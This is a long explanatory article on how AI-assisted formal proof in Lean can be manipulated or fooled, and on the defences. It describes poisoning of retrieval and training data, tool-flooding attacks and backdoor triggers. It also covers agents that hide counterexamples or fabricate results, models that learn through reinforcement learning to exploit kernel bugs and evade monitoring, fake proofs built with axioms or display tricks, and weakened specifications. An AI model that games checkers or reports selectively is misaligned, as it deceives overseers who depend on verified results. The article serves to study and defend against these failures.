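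In his reply to Dickson, Omohundro passed on a prediction that AI would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and Claude's proofs have gone beyond that. But rapid progress in proving theorems is weak evidence that AI will soon be reliable at writing world models and specifications, because an AI system has no equivalent of the kernel for checking whether it has written those correctly.

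AI systems will still do a growing share of that writing, so their honesty matters again. Ammann designed the programme so that nobody has to trust its AI agents blindly, but she acknowledges that how much they can contribute still depends on how aligned and reliable they are. An agent trying to get an unsafe system approved would do better to suggest a world model with one assumption that makes the system appear safe than to write a false proof, which a sound checker would reject.

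## Could someone manipulate the guidance?

Someone probably could, although nobody seems to have published an attack on a premise selector or a theorem prover. Researchers have manipulated similar search tools in other AI systems, in some cases by adding only about 1 per cent to the material the tool searches. As long as a sound checker examines every proof, such an attack can't make a false theorem pass. But it could still prevent proofs, waste computation, or influence which properties a report mentions.

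### Who could interfere, and through what?

A company might want a competitor's system to fail certification, a developer might want to hide a flaw, and an AI system might have aims of its own. The table shows how they could influence the guidance.

| Route | Who could use it | Possible effects |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Anyone who publishes text or proofs that developers collect | The model fails on chosen topics |
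| The library and other retrieved text | Contributors, or someone who takes over a contributor's account | A needed premise drops out of the top k, or the model follows bad advice |
| The wording of the goal | Whoever writes the code or the formal statement | The search takes longer or fails |
| The proving model | Its provider, or the model itself | The model skips some properties, chooses misleading definitions or reports selectively |

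*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) notes that the kernel rejects wrong proofs no matter who proposes them. However, the kernel cannot detect that a proof or property has been left out.

The kernel also can't check whether a definition means what its name suggests. Suppose a model has to prove that `combine` is safe, and it defines "safe" to mean that the program always answers either allow or deny. Every program of this type is safe by that definition, so the kernel accepts the proof.

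A poisoned neural network inside a specification would have a similar effect. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) considers systems in which a network recognises concepts in an image and a logical program reasons about them. An attacker tampers with some of the network's training data so that a hidden trigger in an image changes which concepts the network recognises. The program is unchanged but receives false inputs. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss specifications that use a network to recognise harm, and these would have the same weakness.

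The published attack closest to one on a prover targets a neural network that predicts whether a set of logical clauses has a solution. *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) describes ways to change a problem that provably leave the answer the same. For example, the four clauses about x and y in the first section contradict one another, so adding a fifth can't create a solution. If the network's prediction changes after such an edit, one of its two predictions is wrong. This network gives an answer without a proof, so an attacker can turn a right answer into a wrong one. If a kernel checks a prover's proofs, the same kind of attack could only make the prover miss a proof.

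### Crowding out the right premise

Someone who can add entries to a library can sabotage a selector without adding anything false. MePo, for example, gives less weight to common symbols. In the earlier example, it selected the lemma about reversing joined lists because `reverse` occurred only 20 times. Adding 34 more mentions of `reverse`, in true but pointless lemmas, would bring the count to 54 and lower the lemma's score to just below the pass mark of 0.6, so MePo would no longer select it.

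In *ToolFlood*, Jawad and Brunel (2026) tested this idea on AI agents that search a catalogue of software tools. They added fake tools whose descriptions resembled the requests they expected. In a catalogue of 11,759 tools, an average of 145 fake ones took all five places in the results for 91 per cent of new requests of the targeted kind. The agents then chose a fake tool about 95 per cent of the time.

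The attackers didn't need to know which encoder the catalogue used. When they designed 30 fake tools with a different encoder, these still took all five places in the results for 69 to 87 per cent of requests. Returning ten results when the attackers had prepared for five offered some protection, reducing the share of requests that returned only fake tools from 82 to 52 per cent.

A premise selector that compares vectors works in much the same way, and an attacker wouldn't have to fill its whole list to remove a useful premise. In the LeanHammer example, the premise that completed the proof ranked 18th out of 32, so 15 new lemmas that matched the goal better would have pushed it off the list.

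Getting those lemmas into the library would be harder, though. Jawad and Brunel studied open catalogues, where anyone with a free account can publish, not vetted ones. A tool's description can also contain any text, whereas a lemma needs a proof that Lean accepts.

The damage would depend on how much the prover relies on search. When Ye and colleagues replaced relevant examples with random ones in their test, the score fell by less than four percentage points. On artificial problems that build on one another, their system solved 19.8 per cent when it could keep its earlier results, and 7.3 per cent when they emptied its library before each problem.

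Tampering would harm some other provers less. *TheoremBench* (2026) found that supplying useful premises helped DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Goedel-Prover-V2 a lot, but Goedel-Prover-SFT hardly at all. In *WybeCoder* (2026), library search increased computation without helping agents verify more programs. But tampering could do more harm than making the results random, since even ReProver's untampered suggestions made LeanHammer perform worse than it did with no premises.

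Sabotage would also be hard to recognise. *DAPS* (2026) reports that earlier selectors found less than 3 per cent of the needed premises for competition-style goals, which differed from their training data. A team that saw such a low score in its own project couldn't tell from the score alone whether sabotage had caused it.

### Bad advice in the search results

When a language model writes the proof, search results become part of its input and can affect more than its choice of lemmas. Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026) tested this in *CodePoisonRAG* with models that look up code examples before writing a program. They added 85 examples to a library of about 12,000. Each contained a security flaw and comments describing the code as safe. All 85 appeared in the top three results for the matching task, and the models reproduced the flaw in 80 to 93 per cent of cases. Adding security advice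 to the prompt reduced this to between 40 and 71 per cent.

Ordinary performance tests might not reveal such an attack. *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) reports that a single planted example made about 48 per cent of one model's programs vulnerable but had a negligible effect on its general performance.

Models also differ in how easily retrieved text misleads them. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tried 15 attacks on five models. Seven worked on GPT-5.3, the most resistant model, and 14 worked on Llama 4.

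The retrieval results probably apply to agents that write proofs, because these agents also search a library and read what they find. The success rates don't apply, since no kernel checked the programs in these experiments. Lean rejects an invalid proof step suggested by planted text, so the agent only loses time, but it has no grounds to reject a convenient extra assumption or a weak definition.

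### Poisoned training data

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models on text that included planted documents designed to make the models write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. About 250 documents were enough for every model size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training data.

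A prover with a similar flaw could output gibberish whenever a goal mentions a certain product, yet still do well on every benchmark. The kernel would reject the gibberish, so the team verifying that product would see only that the prover had not found a proof.

Nobody has shown this kind of manipulation in a prover. Souly and colleagues mostly planted simple behaviours, such as producing gibberish or switching from English to German. They tested how one behaviour held up under further training on clean data, and it gradually weakened. Developers can also discard training proofs that Lean rejects. That would remove gibberish proofs, but not valid proofs that teach the model poor strategies. It also wouldn't remove poisoned web text that the model saw before it learned to write proofs.

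### Choosing unhelpful names

Whoever writes a program chooses the names in it, and those names can slow a prover down. *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers* (Li, 2026) used 68 theorems from the Natural Number Game, a teaching game that builds up arithmetic in Lean from a few axioms. Li replaced more and more of the letters in the game's names with random characters and asked five models to prove the theorems.

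All five models took longer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o also proved fewer theorems, while DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 showed no significant drop in accuracy. Partly garbled names sometimes did more harm than completely random ones, perhaps because the remaining clues distracted the models. Deliberately misleading names might therefore be even worse, but the experiment didn't include any. It also didn't let the models read Lean's error messages and try again, though doing so might have reduced the effect.

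Provers are sensitive to wording even when nobody is trying to exploit this, so an awkward name is weak evidence of sabotage. A team could replace all names with neutral ones before the search, though this would probably slow the prover too.

### Reporting only the good news

Some AI agents decide what to verify as well as how. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) describes agents that infer what each function in a program should do, select the checks it needs and interpret the counterexamples. A conventional solver runs the checks. An agent could manipulate the result by leaving out a check that the program would probably fail.

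Suppose an agent examines 20 properties of a system, proves 14, finds counterexamples to three and runs out of time on the other three. If its report contains only the 14 theorems, every line is true and the kernel accepts every proof. The agent could also report the three counterexamples as timeouts, which would look much less alarming.

An agent can't prove a false theorem by trying repeatedly, but it can keep changing the statement until it becomes provable. If each new version has an independent 10 per cent chance of leaving out the case in which the system fails, the chance that at least one of ten versions does so is 65 per cent. In statistics, selective reporting can similarly make a false result look true. If there is no real effect, 20 independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold have a 64 per cent chance of at least one positive result.

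Statements can also drift without bad intent. *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (2026) describes a project in which researchers used ChatGPT to explore proof strategies for a two-tank control system. When they later compared the files with their original outline, they found changes to definitions, assumptions, boundary conventions and public claims.

No study here shows a prover deliberately hiding results, and evidence from other kinds of research is mixed. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a benchmark in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80 per cent of the cases inspected. *ResearchGym* (2026) audited 46 runs by research agents and found that in some of them the agents had made up results or combined the best figures from incompatible set-ups.

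By contrast, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reviewed all the code and model calls behind two AI-written papers and found no hidden or misrepresented results. The agents dropped marketable claims and reported negative findings instead, although 7 of 11 people had predicted cherry-picking. Two papers are a small sample, but they show that AI agents don't always report results selectively.

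An agent may also report selectively to please its user. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff compare versions of a product. In some sessions, users wanted a positive result and the agent suggested tricks such as removing data from bad days. A developer hoping for a certificate would put a verification agent under the same pressure.

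### Why informal proofs are more exposed

An informal proof has no kernel to check it, so a person or a language model has to judge whether it is right. Manipulation can therefore lead to a false conclusion as well as a failure to find a proof.

The step from ab = ac to b = c needs the premise that a is not 0, and a reader following the main argument may not notice if a proof omits it. In Lean, the lemma for this step requires a proof that a is not 0, and the theorem remains unproved until someone supplies one.

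Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, tried to make such gaps easier to see. Their system rewrites an informal argument as a series of states, each listing what the argument has established so far. Each step from one state to the next needs a citation, a computation or a fact from the problem to justify it. A language model then judges whether the justification covers everything that changed.

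They tested the method on 95 proofs from 15 fields, each with one planted error. For comparison, the same model, GPT-5.5, judged each proof as a whole.

| Planted error | Proofs | Caught step by step | Caught by one overall judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 32 | 29 | 20 |
| Made-up citation | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Arithmetic error | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Circular reasoning | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Misapplied theorem | 14 | 13 | 13 |

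Almost all of the improvement was in spotting hidden premises, as Saldivar and Slivinski had predicted. A wrong number is visible in either format, but a missing premise is easier to spot when each step has to account for every change.

Step-by-step judging still missed 3 of the 32 hidden premises, or about 9 per cent. If someone could submit ten different flawed proofs, each with that chance of success, at least one would pass 63 per cent of the time, whereas a sound kernel would reject all ten. The true risk could be higher, because the program that planted the errors wasn't designed to fool these judges.

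Errors in informal reasoning can also do damage without an attacker. *ProofStudio* (2026) mentions that OpenAI withdrew three AI-written mathematics manuscripts because a sign error invalidated one argument and two proofs that depended on it.

### Using several provers and looking for disproofs

Using several provers is a good defence against suppression, because a single accepted proof is enough. If an attack gives each of four provers a 50 per cent chance of missing a proof, and they fail independently, all four miss it only about 6 per cent of the time. But provers that share training data or a search tool may fail together. A team would do better to combine different designs, such as the neural selector and the symbol-counting one that proved different theorems in the tests by Zhu and colleagues.

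Combining judges helps less with informal proofs, because the other judges have to outvote one that is wrong. Saldivar and Slivinski compared their system with two models that judged whole answers to 185 exam questions. At least one of the three accepted a wrong answer to 15 of the questions, but all three did so for only two. Requiring at least two to accept an answer improved the results only slightly: 93.6 per cent of the accepted answers were correct, compared with between 91.4 and 93.3 per cent for each judge alone.

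A team can also ask independent provers to disprove each property. This makes it harder for one agent to hide a counterexample by reporting a timeout, since another may find it and Lean can check the disproof. Failing to find a counterexample is much weaker evidence than a checked disproof, especially if the provers share a blind spot.

### Protecting the library

CSLib, the Lean library for computer science, has a policy that limits tampering. AI tools may only advise, and people review everything before it enters the library (*CSLib*, 2026). Reviewers can reject misleading comments and floods of pointless lemmas, but they may miss 15 lemmas that look reasonable. Having people read several million AI-written lines would also be impractical.

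Automatic defences have a mixed record. Jawad and Brunel tested six against 100 fake tools. The table shows how often fake tools took all five places and how often the agent chose one of them.

| Defence | All five results fake | Agent chose a fake tool |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 85% |
| Filter for hidden instructions | 89% | 85% |
| Combine keyword and vector search | 86% | 84% |
| Remove near duplicates | 75% | 84% |
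| Prefer varied results | 40% | 75% |
| Rank by publisher's reputation | 56% | 69% |
| At most two tools per publisher | 0% | 41% |

The per-publisher limit worked best, but an attacker with several accounts could get around it. Combining keyword and vector search barely helped here, whereas in *Semantic Chameleon* it cut the attack's success at the retrieval stage from 38 per cent to zero. That attack needed the system to retrieve two planted documents together, which makes it easier to disrupt.

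Detectors can fail when an attack is strongest. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) tested a detector that looks for unusual retrieval scores. It stopped 59 of 60 bad answers when the attacker had planted one passage, but none when the attacker had planted five. Telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence increased the share of answers that endorsed the attacker's claim from 35 to 61 per cent on one set of questions with one planted passage.

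Defences can also introduce errors. On the same questions, Dahal and Xiong checked every case where a filter had changed whether the answer mentioned the attacker's claim. The filter had prevented 16 bad answers and caused six new ones. A filter for suspicious lemmas could likewise remove some that a proof needs, so a team should also measure how many proofs fail because of the filter when there is no attack.

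A prover is safer if it doesn't depend completely on its premise selector. The Isabelle prover in *Vibe Coding an LLM-powered Theorem Prover* (2026) treats selected premises as hints and doesn't restrict the search to them, so a missing premise makes the proof harder to find but not impossible.

### Fixing the list of properties in advance

The best protection against selective reporting is to publish the list of properties before the search begins and require each one to be reported as proved, disproved or unresolved. The list should include the exact formal statements, since an agent could otherwise weaken them later. The Isabelle project on the two tanks adopted a "theory frame" of this kind, which fixes the authorised statements, definitions, assumptions and public claims. *Lean Atlas* (2026) describes a tool that makes such a list easier to review by selecting the definitions that can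 change a theorem's meaning and omitting those that matter only for its proof.

Scientists use preregistration for the same purpose, but it works poorly if they can run the experiment first. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that anyone can try an analysis on a released language model before registering it. A developer could similarly run a prover in private and then commit only to the properties it had already proved. Someone other than the developer should therefore write the list of properties, preferably before the system is finished.

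Someone could also manipulate the outcome through the search settings. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists many choices that researchers can adjust after seeing results, including the prompt, the tools, the retrieved documents and the rule for repeating failed runs. In verification, these choices can determine which true statements remain unresolved. If the settings are public, an outsider can repeat the search with a different prover and check whether the same properties remain unproved.

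## Can a false proof pass the checker?

A false proof can pass the checker, though this rarely happens. In July 2026, Lean's kernel and a second, independently written checker both accepted a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers, because each program had a bug. Lean's developers fixed the kernel within hours and later added checkers with proofs of their own soundness. Such bugs are more dangerous when a strong AI system searches for the proofs, because training can teach it to exploit them.

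### Why search skill matters once the checker has a flaw

The argument that a bad guess can't make a false statement pass holds only if the checker is sound for every candidate proof. If the checker wrongly accepts even a few candidates, whether an accepted statement is true depends partly on which candidates the search produces.

If one candidate proof in a trillion exploits a flaw in the checker, a program that tries a billion random candidates has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding one. Reinforcement learning changes this, because it makes whatever earned a reward more likely next time. For example, a model might validly prove 10 per cent of its training problems but, once in a million attempts, find by chance a trick that the checker always accepts. If each round of training reinforces a strategy in proportion to its success rate, the odds of using the trick rise tenfold per round. The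 model then uses the trick in half of its attempts after six rounds and in 99 per cent after eight.

Anything follows from a contradiction, so a model that can make the kernel accept a proof of "False" can use the same trick to "prove" any statement and its negation. Given 900 true statements and 100 false ones, a model that doesn't use the trick might prove 500 of the true ones, while a model that does would "prove" all 1,000. Acceptance would then no longer be evidence that a statement is true.

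In *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, de Moura calls the kernel's soundness essential for AI safety and warns that reinforcement learning agents will exploit every shortcut. This is still a prediction, since Breitner, who works on Lean's checkers, has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

According to the Collatz conjecture, every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

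On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the conjecture is false. The proof contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it. So did a week-old copy of nanoda, the main external checker, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False" and reported the bug. According to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), the developers had a fix ready one hour later. They released it the same day in Lean 4.32.2.

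The kernel did not check one part of certain data type definitions. Nanoda did, but it lacked a different check. Kumar's proof used both bugs, so it passed both programs. Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's bug, and an updated version was available about a week before Gopinathan's report.

The false proof could also pass comparator, the tool that automates Lean's recommended sandbox procedure for untrusted proofs, because comparator relied on the same faulty kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that the bug worked against comparator and advises anyone who deals with malicious proofs to update nanoda as well.

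Kumar believes the timing of the two bugs was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggested another explanation, that models had recently become strong enough to find the kernel bug.

A third checker, Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because Carneiro had modelled the affected part on the kernel's code. The three checkers therefore provided less protection than three independent ones would have.

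### The bug hunt

The Lean developers had fixed another kernel bug six days before the Lean 4.32.2 release. Patrick Hulin found it with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), exploiting the bug required hostile code to run in the same process as the kernel. Comparator keeps such code out of the kernel's process, so it was not affected.

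After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. They found and fixed several more programming mistakes. Nanoda caught every one, so a false proof based on any of them would have failed the second check. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) links to a second postmortem, dated 24 August, on the search for soundness bugs.

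By comparison, *Lean4Lean* notes that nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel during its entire release history. This may be partly because people had done little searching for one. The 2026 spike in bugs that Breitner described also affected other proof assistants.

### Fakes that don't need a kernel bug

Many false "proofs" break none of the kernel's rules. Anyone can add an axiom, which is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and it also shows whether the proof uses `sorry`. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses at most three standard axioms, so any other entry in the list needs an explanation.

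*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a very short "proof" of the theorem that Lean marked as correct. Ilunga's team at the security company Trail of Bits had found a text-handling function whose compiled version gave a different answer from its logical definition. By one calculation a piece of text was empty, and by the other it wasn't, which is a contradiction. Lean accepted the proof because it used an option that trusts the result of compiled code, not because of a bug in the kernel. Lean records that trust as an extra axiom, and that entry exposed the proof.

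Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* presents seven small files that all build in Lean 4.34.1. One is a valid proof that 2 + 2 = 4. Five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one that 1 is a prime number. The axiom list exposes two of the six fakes. A third skips the kernel, so it fails when someone runs the kernel on the finished proof. The other three change what the symbols or definitions mean. They pass every kernel, including nanoda, because the statements they actually prove are true.

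The table shows which check catches each kind of fake.

| Kind of fake | How it works | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | Leaves part of the proof out | The axiom list |
| Added axiom | Assumes what it should prove | The axiom list |
| Trusted compiled code | Relies on a compiler error | The axiom list |
| Skipped check | Keeps the proof away from the kernel | Running a kernel on the finished proof |
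| Display trick | Makes the statement look like a different one | Comparison with a trusted statement, or reading the definitions |
| Kernel bug | Gets an invalid proof accepted | A kernel without that bug |

The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead. For an honest attempt, the axiom list is a useful test. But a malicious file can redefine Lean's own commands, so a list printed while that file is loaded isn't trustworthy. Comparator instead examines the exported proof. It rejects any axiom the user hasn't permitted, according to Reservoir, Lean's package index. The user still has to trust the sandbox, the operating system and the hardware.

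Sutherland confirmed that the five main theorems in the Riemann hypothesis proof depend only on the three standard axioms. He also compared 8,322 Mathlib files byte for byte with the official copies, which rules out altered definitions in the library.

### Is a second checker worth having?

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, thinks the Collatz case shows that second checkers add little. His disagreement with de Moura goes back to two ways of designing a proof assistant, which Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* explains. In one, only the kernel can create a "theorem", so the system doesn't need to store the proof. In the other, which Lean and Rocq use, the system keeps the complete proof object, which a separate program can check.

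In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) argues that the first design has made stored proofs unnecessary for half a century. He compares stored proofs, which take up a lot of memory, to a spare car that you tow everywhere on a trailer and that also fails to start when your own car breaks down. He knows of no case in which an independent checker caught a false proof that a proof assistant's kernel had accepted, and in the Collatz case nanoda failed too.

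Paulson also blames the Collatz bug on stored proofs. Systems that store proofs tend to build complicated features into the kernel, such as the data type definitions that caused this bug. Several bugs in Rocq's kernel had a similar origin. Isabelle instead derives data types and recursive functions from a few basic rules, so a mistake in that code can't create a contradiction. Paulson admits that this takes a great deal of work, and Isabelle has had soundness bugs as well. He advises anyone who cares mainly about soundness to use the simpler systems HOL Light or HOL4, or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light.

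De Moura draws the opposite conclusion from the same case. The false proof needed two different bugs in two programs, and an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected it. Some people suggested restricting the features that let a Lean file send definitions straight to the kernel, but De Moura considers this misguided because an attacker could also tamper with Lean's compiled files or its memory. He wants the kernel to reject bad definitions by itself, in a separate process, which stored proofs make possible.

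The bugs from July and August support de Moura on this point. Checking an exported proof avoided Hulin's bug, and nanoda caught all the mistakes found in the search with OpenAI. These cases show that a second checker can stop a proof that the first would accept. They aren't quite the cases Paulson asked for, since people found the bugs by looking for them and nobody had relied on a false proof.

Paulson's argument for simpler kernels is harder to answer, and it doesn't depend on his view of stored proofs, since a team could keep storing proofs and still move complicated features out of the kernel. Lean's developers are already partly doing this. Arthur Adjedj is leading a renovation of the kernel and working on simpler ones, and Breitner has begun building a tool that translates Lean's data type definitions into more basic forms.

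Developers can also test checkers before an attacker does. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of Lean checkers, runs each one on valid and invalid proofs and ranks them primarily by how few invalid proofs they accept. By December 2026 it had 36 checkers, and its tests include the Collatz bug.

### Checkers that come with a proof

Tests can only find bugs that someone thought to test for, so Breitner supervised Claude in writing con-leche, the first Lean checker written in Lean with a proof of its own consistency. The proof shows that every collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, which is a mathematical structure in which all of those theorems are true. "False" is not true in any structure, so con-leche can never accept a proof of it.

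The result assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Gödel showed that a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Con-leche's proof follows a model of Lean that Carneiro developed earlier. As *Lean4Lean* explains, that work showed that Lean is consistent if standard set theory remains consistent when we add axioms saying that certain very large infinite sets exist.

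Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. This is a little circular, since people wanted con-leche because of bugs they had found in that kernel. But the argument fails only if the proof exploits such a bug. Anyone can also check the proof with other kernels, which seems sensible given that an AI wrote it.

The proof also covers con-leche's source code but not the compiler that turns it into a running program. Ilunga's discovery shows that compiled Lean code can behave differently from its logical definition. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then used the verification tool Aeneas to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. A bug in Lean's compiler is unlikely to appear in Rust's too, so at least one version would probably reject a false proof.

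Since October 2026, Lean has included both programs, along with nanoda and lean4lean. A single command can check a project with all four, the official kernel, and a version of the official kernel that stops if it detects memory corruption. De Moura expects Carneiro and his collaborators to finish verifying lean4lean within months.

If an attacker has a 20 per cent chance of knowing an unfixed bug in any given kernel, the chance of knowing one in each of five kernels is 0.03 per cent, provided the bugs are independent. The real chance is probably higher, since lean4lean shared a bug with the official kernel, and con-ron shares its algorithm with con-leche. The attacker also has to exploit all five bugs in a single proof, as Kumar did with two.

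These safeguards cover only proofs checked by such a kernel, which most neural network verifiers don't use. They also can't show that a theorem states the right requirement.

### Proofs that are hard to recheck

Independent checking is most useful if many people can do it, but some AI-written proofs are too big to check on an ordinary computer. When Anthropic asked the mathematician Kevin Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He writes on Xena that he could compile it only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

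The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that many people can still check a proof that is 17 million lines long. The Lean community reports that dozens of people compiled it within a day and obtained the same exported file. A compromised computer could have given one of them a false result, but it is very unlikely that all of them got the same false result this way.

A proof of the general Courtade–Kumar theorem has more than 50 million lines, and some people are proposing libraries of over a billion. De Moura acknowledges that the current method of exporting a whole project and checking it from the beginning doesn't scale that far. He wants more compact export files and checkers that can process only what has changed.

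Speed isn't the main obstacle. Con-leche checks all 2.5 million lines of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads. If checking time grew in proportion to the number of lines, a billion lines would take about 11 hours. That is acceptable for a single check but not after every edit, and memory may run out first.

### Would anyone notice a fake?

In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, two formal methods specialists, Max and Thomas, bet $256 on whether a false proof could fool experts for long. Max wins if, within a year, an AI-generated Lean proof passes comparator and at least two experienced Lean programmers discuss it, but nobody finds the flaw for 48 hours or more. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtle error in the statement.

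Max and de Moura both expect some AI system to cheat in Lean. Max points out that reinforcement learning regularly produces models that cheat, and that AI companies have strong reasons to train on Lean proofs. He also thinks it's unclear whether OpenAI found all its Lean bugs by searching for them or found some when a model cheated in training. De Moura mentions only the deliberate search.

Thomas, who writes and reviews the kind of Lean code that such tricks use, expects experts to catch a fake quickly. The exported proof contains only data, so reviewers can examine it without running hostile code. Tricks also tend to fail when someone examines them in a different way. For example, if you write the faulty definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary Lean code, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel. A program could apply this test to every definition in a project.

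The Collatz case fits Thomas's view, and Max concedes that anyone who reviewed that proof, including Claude, could tell it was cheating. But the proof was small and its claim was sensational. Thomas worries more about a small trick hidden in a huge project, since language models can easily write 100 million lines. A routine theorem about a company's software would also attract far less attention than the Collatz conjecture, and a training run can produce more proofs than anyone could read.

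Rechecking a random sample of accepted proofs with a second kernel would help during training. If 1 per cent of a model's accepted proofs exploit a kernel bug, a random sample of 500 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one, which the second kernel would reject if it doesn't share the bug. The developers could then fix the bug before training made the exploit common. Max and Thomas are particularly concerned about what happens if nobody notices the exploit, because a model that has learned to get past both the kernel and the company's monitoring can probably fool many people too.

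## Who checks that the proved statement is the right one?

A person or another AI model has to check that the formal statement matches the intended requirement, because a proof kernel can't. A model's translation of a requirement into Lean is a learned guess, like a conjectured lemma. Unlike a false lemma, though, a wrong specification can have a valid proof. Experts make these mistakes too. AI audits found errors in 11 of 50 theorem statements that mathematicians had written and reviewed by hand.

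### A plausible version of Fermat's Last Theorem

Writing on Xena, Buzzard gives a Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. With the letters changed, it reads:

```
∀ x y z n : ℕ, n > 2 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

The original theorem is about positive integers, but Lean's natural numbers, written ℕ, include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the Lean statement is false. Lean still accepts it because a statement has to be meaningful but doesn't have to be true.

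A mistake that makes the formal statement false does limited harm, since nobody can prove it. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026), a scheme for grading Lean proofs, gives the example of the inequality √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2, which holds for all a and b that are at least 0. If the Lean version requires both to be at least 1, it has a valid proof, but the proof doesn't cover a = 0.1 and b = 0.9.

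| Mistake | Example | Can it be proved? |
|---|---|---|
| The statement is false | Fermat's Last Theorem with zeros | No |
| It covers too few cases | The inequality for a and b of at least 1 | Yes |
| Its conditions contradict each other | A claim about numbers above 3 and below 2 | Yes, whatever it claims |
| A default value fills a gap | The inequality for a = 10 and b = −1 | Yes |

Lean's square root function has to return a value for every real number, so the library sets √(−10) to 0. The inequality in the last row then becomes 0 ≤ 4.5, which is true but has nothing to do with real square roots.

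*AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) includes the instructions for a model that translates theorems into Lean. The instructions describe wrong, vacuous and trivial statements as the most common failure, and tell the model to leave a proof unfinished rather than weaken the statement.

### Lean code for a different theorem

OpenAI's batch of mathematics papers included 290 theorems with Lean code. In his November 2026 review, Buzzard reports that for around 38 of them (13 per cent), the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. Buzzard has the impression that some of the formalisations were unfinished when the company published them.

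For example, one paper presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper rather than the conjecture, though Buzzard considers that impressive in itself.

A newer case is OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, in six papers dated 4 December 2026. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean checked a proof that one counterexample exists. One is enough to disprove the conjecture, but the papers also state that there are infinitely many counterexamples, which the Lean theorem doesn't cover.

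A project can be labelled "proved" when its proof covers less than the intended claim. Mickus and Petkevičius examined ten sub-projects on the Prove2Me platform aimed at multiplying whole numbers faster. The platform marked five as proved. Three of those had proofs of the full claim, and the other two had proofs only of special cases with fixed constants. In one session, an AI model added 21 valid theorems to the project without proving the one it was working towards.

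### Why a statement can take thousands of lines

The statement about Fermat fits on one line because Lean already has definitions of whole numbers and powers. If Mathlib lacks a concept, someone has to define it first, and the meaning of the theorem depends on that definition. Buzzard describes a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The statement alone, without any proof, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

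Reviewers can skip the proved lemmas because, as Mickus and Petkevičius note, these can't change the meaning of the main theorem. But reviewers may still have to read a lot of definitions that the theorem depends on. The company Axiom recently proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines from an AI-generated library, and about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that the statement depends on. These include the definitions of the sporadic groups, 26 exceptional cases that fit no general pattern. Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked the sporadic group definitions carefully.

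He thinks the proof by Axiom's system is the best evidence that the statement is right. If one sporadic group had a wrong definition, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. But this reasoning applies only to mistakes that make a theorem false. If a definition were so broad that it fitted every group, the theorem would be trivially true, and the system could still prove it.

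### Two tests of AI-written specifications

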